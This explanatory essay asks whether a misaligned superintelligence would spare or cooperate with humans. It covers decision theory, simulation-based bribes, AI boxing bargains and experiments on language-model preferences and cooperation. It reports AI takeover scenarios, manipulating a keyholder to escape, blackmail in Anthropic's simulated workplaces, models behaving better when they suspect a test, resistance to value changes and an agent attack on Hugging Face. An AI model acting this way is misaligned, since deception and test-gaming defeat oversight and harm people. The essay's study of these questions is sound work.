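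Here the AI has to trust people, because it delivers first, and people have not always earned that trust. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, which they had no intention of paying. If Anyone Builds It condemns this and says that safety researchers should not make promises to AIs that they don't mean to keep, even in an experiment. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs make contracts and sue over them would give an AI a better reason to expect payment, but the AI would still have to believe that the offer was real and not a test.

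## Cooperation for fear of being predicted, simulated or watched

Some writers think an AI might have a reason to treat people well even if they could no longer punish it, offer it useful labor, or hold it to its promises. It might cooperate with agents that reason as it does, without any threat or contract between them. Or it might suspect that someone is testing it and will reward mercy. Both arguments are meant to work even on an AI that cares only about paperclips.

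### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. The police have arrested both, and each must confess or stay silent. Neither cares what happens to the other.

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year each | Twinky 10 years, clone free |
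| Twinky confesses | Twinky free, clone 10 years | 5 years each |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent compares what its options would cause, holding fixed everything it can't affect. Twinky can't affect her clone's choice. If the clone stays silent, Twinky goes free by confessing and serves a year otherwise. If the clone confesses, Twinky serves five years by confessing and ten otherwise. She does better by confessing either way, so she confesses. Her clone reasons the same way, so they serve five years each, when they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

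*Logical decision theory* is a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy or accurate prediction of its reasoning. Twinky and her clone will make the same choice because they reason identically, like two calculators of the same model working out the same sum. If both stay silent, Twinky serves one year, and if both confess, she serves five, so she stays silent. Her silence doesn't cause her clone's silence. She chooses it because, under this theory, she ignores the possibility that an identical mind reaches a different answer.

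Silence can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. Let m be the chance that the other prisoner makes the same choice as Twinky, whether she stays silent or confesses. She expects to serve m + 10(1 − m) years if she stays silent and 5m years if she confesses, so silence is better when m is above 10/14, or about 71%.

A third view, evidential decision theory, also recommends silence here, because Twinky's own silence is good evidence that her clone is silent too. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe it as choosing the act that gives you the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory adds the condition that you hold fixed whatever you can't control. They think that, put this way, the evidential policy is far from clearly irrational.

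The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to base ethics on this kind of reasoning in his book *Good and Real* (2006). Roughly, he argued that when I decide whether to make a sacrifice to help someone, I should consider what would happen if agents in positions like mine generally helped, even though my choice doesn't cause theirs. Since I could be the one who needs help, self-interest would lead me to something like the Golden Rule. This argument would give the paperclip AI a reason to follow the rule only if it believed that its choice about humans was linked to other agents' choices that affect how many paperclips it gets. Humans are not copies of it, and an AI that already controls the Earth may need no help from anyone like them.

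### What humans would have to offer

Nate Soares, who developed a logical decision theory called functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that people misunderstand such theories if they expect them to make AIs kind. An agent that follows one cooperates with its copy because it gets more of what it wants that way. If its partner were instead a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the agent would do better by cheating, because the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does. Soares thinks that people who build a powerful AI without knowing how it will treat them are in the rock's position.

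*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that someone who cares about fairness doesn't face the dilemma, because they would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit them. To get a real dilemma, we have to imagine humans playing against something like an alien that only cares about sorting pebbles and has no sense of fairness to keep it from exploiting a cooperative partner.

Soares considers someone who does have something to offer the paperclip AI, because they hold the key to its box. They will let it out if it will later give humanity half of the universe it can reach. Once out, an AI that follows causal decision theory would keep everything, since doing so can't put it back in the box. An AI that follows logical decision theory might hand over half, but only if the person's decision to release it depended on whether it would.

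Let f be the share of the universe that people ask for in return for releasing an AI. Suppose they always release an AI that will hand over this share, and let s be the chance that they keep an AI locked up if it won't. An AI that will hand over the share ends up with 1 − f, while one that won't has a 1 − s chance of getting everything. Handing over the share is therefore better for the AI only if s is greater than f. If people ask for half the universe, they would have to catch more than half of the AIs that intend to cheat.

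Suppose that the person with the key can't understand the AI's code, guesses that there is a 50% chance it will hand over half the universe, and releases it because an expected quarter sounds better than what the next AI will offer. They would have made the same guess about a cheat with similar code, so s is 0 and the AI hands over nothing. This resembles Gauthier's problem of telling faithful partners from cheats, except that the AI's theory of choice, rather than Gauthier's disposition to cooperate, is supposed to make it cooperate.

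The AI would gain most by only seeming faithful, like a cheat in Gauthier's theory. Soares imagines that it hides a password in an obscure part of its code and cooperates only with agents that can find it. Alien superintelligences would find the password, but humans would miss it and get nothing. He also thinks that if people could check that an AI would keep such a bargain, and that its idea of a good future matched ours, they could more easily build an AI that did good things without a bargain. In practice, he expects the AI to manipulate whoever holds the key.

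People might do better by asking for less. A single star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe, so the AI should hand one over if s is even slightly above 10⁻²⁴. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become certain enough that the decision to release it had not depended on its later conduct. It could study human brains, or find later that people had inspected the wrong part of its code. He admits that this is a guess, and it is a bold one, because the AI would need to be almost perfectly certain about a past event, even after allowing for any doubt about its own reasoning.

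Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, disagrees with Soares mainly because Noosphere89 expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to follow and researchers to learn to extract what an AI knows. That would let people's decision depend on what the AI would really do. Noosphere89 is therefore predicting that people can meet Soares's condition, not disputing the condition itself.

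The second ground is that the universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many unfriendly AIs. Noosphere89 concludes that the two sides are equally strong and would split everything in half. A reader replied that infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, and that a sensible way of weighting the two groups might give them unequal bargaining power. The reader is right. There are infinitely many multiples of 1,000 and infinitely many other whole numbers, but only one in a thousand whole numbers below a million is a multiple of 1,000.

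### Capable agents can still fight

Even if people did have something to offer, a deal would not be certain. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that very capable agents could still end up in a damaging conflict. Programs that can read each other's code, such as FairBot, can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they follow causal decision theory. Bargaining is harder because many deals are better for both sides than fighting, and each side wants a different one.

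Suppose two AIs must divide 100 star systems, and each must commit before learning what the other has done. Each can insist on 80 or be flexible. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one insists, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both insist, they fight and destroy everything. An AI that thinks the other has a 50% chance of being flexible expects 40 from insisting and 35 from being flexible, so it insists. If both think this, both end up with nothing, even though neither made a mistake given its beliefs when it committed.

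Exact copies that followed logical decision theory would avoid this. Each would see that if it insisted, the other would too, so both would be flexible. But two AIs from different companies might accept the same theory and still reason differently. They might notice different evidence, model the negotiation differently, or have different expectations about whom they will meet. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that sharing a decision theory isn't enough for one agent's choice to determine the other's.

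People often suggest that each AI should demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers. This solves the problem if everyone does it, but an AI that expects others to give in may prefer to demand more. It will also avoid learning what the other side has demanded, because knowing might lead it to give in. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to how confidently some people rule it out. If the AIs did go to war over star systems, people could die even though they had no claim to those systems.

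### Doubts about logical decision theory

An AI might not follow logical decision theory. The theory's supporters often say that agents who follow it do better than those who follow causal decision theory, and so will come to dominate. DiGiovanni replies that a causal agent that foresees a situation where cooperating would benefit it can commit in advance to cooperating.

Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, thinks the theory gives wrong answers. In one case, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, and will keep it for a single payment of $1. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. Under functional decision theory, you should still refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people tend to leave alone those who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being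 blackmailed and can't now choose not to be. He accepts that people who refuse may face less blackmail over their lives, but says this depends on their environment. If someone punished followers of functional decision theory, it would be better to follow another theory.

Schwarz also complains that the theory is incomplete. To evaluate confession, an agent whose reasoning in fact leads to silence must suppose that the same reasoning leads to confession. This is like supposing that a correct calculation has a different answer, and nobody has good rules for what else would then be different. The answer seems obvious for Twinky and her clone, but it is much less obvious how a human's decision to open a box would change if a future superintelligence's reasoning came out differently. The hope that AIs will cooperate with humans depends on cases like the second.

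He suggests another way to get cooperation, which is for Twinky to care about her clone's sentence as much as her own. Under causal decision theory, she should then stay silent. If the clone is silent, her silence reduces their total sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. This is a good way to design a cooperative agent, but it works by giving the agent a friendly goal, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation from an AI whose designers failed to do that.

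### An AI that might be in a simulation

The second argument, at least in its simplest form, needs no unusual decision theory. It is that an AI should consider whether people and the world around them are real before it harms them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the name *anthropic capture* for the situation where an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. If the AI gives enough weight to the possibility that someone is watching, this could restrain it when no physical barrier would, even if the simulators don't exist.

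Ordinary safety tests work in a similar way. Developers can give an AI a fake chance to escape, and an AI that can't tell fake chances from real ones has a reason to turn down every chance. This protection weakens if the AI learns to recognize tests, and current models sometimes behave differently when they suspect one. Soares expects that a superintelligence would know when it had reached the real world, because it could solve problems there that need far more computing power than its makers could fake.

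Matolcsi (2024, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*) accepts that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence, so he relies on a future civilization that has built a friendly superintelligence and spread through much of the universe. That civilization would run many simulations of societies about to build general AI. The simulations would be realistic enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over the world.

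The civilization would reward an AI that took over but then changed its own code so that it would never harm people and would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. The AI would have to do this before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. The civilization would then reveal itself and give the AI ten real planets. An AI that hurt people, or first tried to test whether it was in a simulation, would get at most a computer to run on. An AI that turned out to be in the real world could still take the rest of the universe, but its changed code would still protect the Earth.

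#### When restraint pays

Let c be what sparing humans costs the AI if its world is real, measured as a share of the resources it could control. Let G be the reward from a watching simulator, measured the same way, and p the probability that there is one. Restraint pays when

pG > (1 − p)c,

which means that p must be above c/(c + G). In Matolcsi's example, sparing humans costs one planet and the reward is ten, so the AI should spare them if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If p is 20%, it expects to gain two planets from restraint and lose 0.8.

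Sparing humans might mean giving up much more than a planet, because an AI might want to turn the whole Earth into factories so that it could start colonizing space sooner. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, which is one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million by waiting a year. Ten planets would be far too small a reward to make up for that. But he thinks that enough people would contribute to raise the reward to one part in ten million, which is again ten times what the AI would lose, so it should still spare humans if p is above 9%.

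The AI must also expect the civilization to keep its promise. Commenters on Matolcsi's essay doubted that anyone could bind their distant successors to such a promise. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Once people are safe, they may not want to give up ten planets to save one planet's worth of people in a world that went wrong. Another commenter replied that a young AI wouldn't know whether they would keep the promise either, so it would put the chance at 50% and still accept the deal. If p was 20% before this doubt, it falls to 10%, and restraint is still slightly better for the AI.

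#### Observers who want something else

Why should a simulator reward mercy? Soares points out that it might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Suppose there is also a probability q that the AI is in a simulation whose makers pay the same reward G for getting rid of humans. Restraint then pays when

(p − q)G > (1 − p − q)c.

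If p is 20%, sparing people means giving up one planet, and the possible reward is ten planets, then restraint stops being worthwhile once q is above about 13%. At 15%, for example, the left side is 0.5 planets and the right side is 0.65. If p and q are equal, the possible rewards cancel out, so sparing people is a loss even if the AI gives up very little to do it.

Matolcsi thinks that p is likely to be larger than q, because Earth's own descendants are the most obvious candidates for simulating Earth just before general AI appears, and friendly ones have at least as much reason to do it as unfriendly ones. One commenter answered that an AI that had taken over the universe could run its own simulations, so that its younger self would expect to do well by ignoring human wishes. If AIs were much more likely than humans to win, they would also have far more resources to use for this. Matolcsi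 replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards, not the simulations. Some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible wouldn't give up ten planets to gain one.

It is hard to say who is right because nobody has evidence about what simulators want, though some writers have tried to supply it. Matolcsi says he published his essay mainly to show a future AI that some humans really would reward it for cooperating. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) also tells unfriendly AIs directly that exterminating humanity is not in their interest. An AI that reads such texts learns that people want it to believe these claims, but not whether anyone will be able to reward it.

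#### Whether the survivors could afford it

The number of simulations may not matter to an AI that maximizes expected paperclips, even though running more of them seems to raise p. Matolcsi accepts that such an AI would value a million simulations that each give it ten planets the same as one simulation that gives it ten million planets. He still favours running many simulations in case the AI reasons less carefully, as people often do.

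If only the total amount given up matters, the scheme is a trade between the worlds in which humans succeed and the worlds in which they fail. Suppose humans had a chance h of building a friendly AI. To save one planet in the worlds where they failed, they must give up more than (1 − h)/h planets in the worlds where they succeeded. That is nine planets if h was 10%, and about a billion if h was one in a billion. In the comments, Soares says that if h was around 2⁻⁷⁵, the survivors couldn't save a single star for the losers even by giving up everything they had.

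Few people would put the chance of success anywhere near that low. But Soares distinguishes our uncertainty about success from the share of possible futures in which we succeed. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance because they don't know how hard the problem is, even if nearly every way history could unfold from today leads to the same result. Matolcsi answers that over several years, wars, illnesses and elections make history too unpredictable for the result to be so fixed. He adds that the helpers could come from a civilization whose history split from ours much earlier. Soares grants that small random changes 50 years ago could well have led to success, since different people would have been born. But he says survivors in histories that split off so early would have a vast number of lost populations to rescue and might have little to spare for ours. He thinks it more likely that aliens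 would buy recordings of human brains from the AI that killed us.

#### What the AI must want

An AI also has to want what the simulators can give it. Matolcsi thinks an AI that mainly wants to survive would be the easiest to influence. He would promise it certain survival if it hands power to a friendly successor, a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and at most 25% if it harms them unnecessarily. But an AI that wants paperclips only in the world around it has no use for ten planets somewhere else, so G is 0 and it never gains from restraint.

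Even an AI that accepts the offer may kill people during its takeover. Each killing reduces its reward, but this is a small loss if it makes the AI more likely to gain control of the universe. Matolcsi accepts that such an AI might attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that brought it closer to power.

Some AIs may want something that no decent simulator would give them. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could offer a substitute, but he admits that no acceptable compromise may be possible with some AIs. Suppose an AI's final goal is that no humans exist, and it values this as much as a thousand planets. If p is 20% and the reward is ten planets, it expects to gain two planets' worth from sparing people and lose 800. For any reward the simulators could offer, and any p below 1, a consistent utility function could assign enough value to getting rid of humans to outweigh the reward.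 Logical decision theory doesn't help people against this AI either, because the AI would cooperate with them only in return for something it wanted more than their absence.

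## How present AI systems behave in tests of cooperation

An AI could have the final goal that no humans exist, but whether companies are likely to build one depends on how training shapes an AI's goals. Researchers have started to study this in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict human text, and then to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. Experiments have examined what the models prefer, how they play games like the prisoner's dilemma, and whether they behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

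### Preferences and ability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether more capable models have more consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and then fitted a utility function to the answers.

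A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and not a single number. The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better these curves predict choices that the researchers held back from the fitting, the more the model resembles an agent with one stable utility function.

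The predictions were better for more capable models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the one between tea, coffee and juice. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes.

Larger models were not clearly friendlier. They were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also less willing to accept changes to their values, which Bostrom expects almost any agent to resist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, seemed to value one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

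#### What a forced choice leaves out

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot say that two outcomes are equally good or that it can't compare them. The method therefore assumes much of what the completeness axiom requires. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle answer, it consistently valued the lives equally.

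Other models also often decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model would treat people equally, since it may only have learned that such answers are polite. But the ten-to-one exchange rate is poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans if it had another option.

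*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test of consistency. If a model prefers a new hospital to a new park, it should also prefer a better hospital to the same park. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed the test for a ladder and another outcome if it never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one.

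Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, though the models picked the better of two versions 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. When they could reason before answering, the rates rose to 59% and 74%, but the rate for the Chinese model GLM-4.5 fell from 80% to 71%.

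This test is harsh because a single small dip among seven rates counts as a failure. It is also too easy in one respect, because a model that chose the hospital equally often, however good it was, would pass every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80%, but its choices changed little from one version to the next, so its score may partly reflect indifference to how good the hospital was.

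#### Choices that a model has to carry out

Both of these projects relied on models' answers about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. The team included Goldstein and Salib, whose plan for trade between humans and AIs would work only if AIs want something.

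More capable models had fewer circular preferences when choosing questions (correlation −0.67). But some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, which by itself produces circular preferences. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional work, the correlation without them was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. So more capable models may have more consistent preferences, but the evidence is weaker than *Utility Engineering* suggested.

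Models preferred questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise similar one would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. Avoiding these questions isn't hostile, but people sometimes need unwelcome answers. The models also avoided tedious work, and more capable models avoided it more, although developers have strong commercial reasons to want the opposite.

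#### Whether preferences work as incentives

People can influence an AI with rewards only if the prospect of getting what it prefers changes what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as government policies and saving lives in different countries. Utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were very consistent by this measure.

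Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. Under the prompt's rules, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome highly in one version and low in the other. Other AI models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which reward each entry was written for. Leaving out ties, they preferred the entry written for the better reward 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance.

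The models could have done better work, because judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the prompt told them to try hard. Models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the prize. They may have doubted that the sponsor existed, and an AI that acts over months in the real world might respond to rewards differently. Still, a consistent ranking of outcomes is not enough to show that a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highest. The calculations about trade and punishment do not yet apply to a model that won't.

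### Reasoning and cooperation

In some experiments, models became less cooperative when they reasoned more. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, began with a *public goods game*. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund, which doubles the points and divides them equally among all four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

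GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered directly and in 33% of games when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation by more than half.

They then compared ordinary models with versions designed to reason before answering. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them up so that its partner received 200. These are the percentages of 100 games in which each model gave:

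| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | o1: 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | The same model with extended thinking: 96% |

With reasoning, cooperation fell sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models but only very slightly in Anthropic's. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated even without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

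Cheating hurt the reasoning models when they played together. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned a combined average of 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 that the fund would have added if everyone had always contributed. Groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, which shrank as the game went on.

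Cheating is rational for an agent that cares only about its own points, but an agent that cares equally about both players' points should give up 100 so that its partner gets 200. Rational choice theory allows either goal, and the prompt did not tell the reasoning models which to pursue. Reasoning may have led o1 to treat its own points as the goal, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned and still gave.

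#### Repeated games and newer models

The first large tests of repeated play used models that are now very old. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play against each other and against simple strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving, and if its partner refused to cooperate once, it refused to cooperate for the rest of the game.

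Newer models differ far more in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were about as good as each other at auctions and at guessing what other players would do, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of prisoner's dilemmas they play only once.

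Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than whether it used extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning were within a percentage point of each other. These differences are much smaller than the collapse in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

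One reason may be that these rates depend heavily on the experiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave points to its partner in 96% of Li and Shirado's games, but cooperated only 8% of the time in Affonso's. Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving points to a partner, which sounds generous, whereas Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters. Affonso's models also played many rounds, sometimes against opponents that always cheated.

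Affonso's figures should be read with some caution. The two parts of the experiment should have produced almost 58,000 games, but the reported total is 51,906. The most cooperative model, Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models, so the gap between them may partly reflect their opponents. But there are also large gaps between models that faced the same kinds of opponents, such as GPT-5 Nano at 1.5% and Gemini 3 Flash at 57%.

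A newer experiment suggests that reasoning makes models choosier about whom they cooperate with. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, played against partners with different strategies. They cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, which try to get more than their share. Models without reasoning showed the same pattern less strongly. The difference could come from a sense of fairness, from the disposition Gauthier describes to cooperate only with cooperators, or simply from working out which reply would earn more points.

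#### The last round

The last round of a repeated game can help distinguish these explanations, because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate against cheating. Affonso told the models that their prisoner's dilemmas would last ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth. In similar experiments, people cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

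Gemini 3 Pro behaved like an AI that keeps its agreements only while people can punish it. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds could easily have thought it valued cooperation for its own sake. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation that way, but allows that it may not have applied the usual reasoning about last rounds. Neither model fits the textbook prediction that a perfectly self-interested player who expects the same of its opponent will cheat from the start.

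AIs that cooperate reliably with each other may still not cooperate with humans. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, after the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025; reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026) describes simulated workplaces in which a model could do harm to get around an obstacle to its goals. Models from every major developer Anthropic tested took harmful actions in at least some cases, including blackmail and corporate espionage. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

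In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4, a model it has since replaced, to consider before acting whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

This is roughly what we would expect if believing that a tester is watching can restrain an AI, as the simulation argument supposes. It also means that tests can understate how often a model would cause harm in real use. For example, a model that behaves as Claude Opus 4 did and recognizes 90% of its tests would cause harm in about 11% of them (0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1%), but in about 55% of similar situations that it believes are real.

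The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. Anthropic did not assign beliefs at random. The model reached its own conclusion in each run, so whatever made it suspicious might also have made it cautious. What it wrote about the situation also may not have determined its behaviour. A better experiment would change only the evidence that the situation was a test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in some experiments than in others. Wang and colleagues point out that in most of their experiments it is far from obvious which choice would look right to a researcher, and that the model has to do the work it chooses. A model that picks between explaining a concept and giving relationship advice, for example, has few clues about which one a researcher would prefer, whereas in a blackmail scenario the preferred answer is obvious.

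### An argument about training

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think the trouble begins with how developers train AIs. Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. They call this training "solipsistic" because it treats the world as something that doesn't respond to the AI. The AI learns from a fixed collection of text, gets rewards from a fixed scoring system, and takes fixed tests. But once the AI is in use, people change their behaviour, institutions change their rules, and other AIs adapt to it.

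In one thought experiment, several AI booking services compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes false bookings to get more seats for its own users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise because of demand that doesn't exist. The restaurants end up fully booked but half empty, even though every AI has done its job. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change it.

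Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could not predict how everyone would respond, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, people would react to its predictions, and there would be too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. They add that people in an open society have a right to contest decisions that affect them, even if an AI predicts the results correctly.

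Cooperation in this argument means the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. This is much broader than giving points to a partner. A model could cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma and still contribute to a bad outcome like the one in the restaurant table example. So the high cooperation rates of some Claude models do not refute the argument, and the low rates of GPT-5 Nano do not confirm it.

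The argument is a good reason not to expect cooperation to appear just because an AI gets better at tasks, but it is less convincing as a prediction that cooperation is unlikely. Human text contains many examples of bargaining, broken promises and people adapting to each other, so a model may learn a good deal about them from a fixed dataset. Developers can also train models against opponents that adapt, and Trivedi and colleagues want more research of this kind.

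### Why language models are weak evidence about rational agents

A language model that treats people well may do so because it learned from human writing and because its developers rewarded helpful answers. A rational agent need not have been trained in either way. Models are also trained on text about the games researchers use to test them. Li and Shirado did not tell the models they tested that the public goods game would repeat, partly because the training text might have said that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. A model that cooperates may be repeating what it learned from such text rather than working out what best serves its goals.

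The models also don't fit the theory very well. Many fail the hospital test, and the models don't work harder for the outcomes they rank highest. Their behaviour, good or bad, therefore neither supports nor refutes a claim about ideally rational agents. The hypothetical AI that values only paperclips is a better counterexample because its preferences satisfy the axioms by construction.

The stakes in these games are also tiny. A model can't spend its points, and cheating gives it no lasting power over its partner. A model's choice to give up 100 points reveals little about what an AI would do if it could take most of what people own and nobody could stop it.

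Experiments like these are more useful for predicting what today's training methods will produce, but even then, a good result for one model may not hold for a later model from the same company. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.
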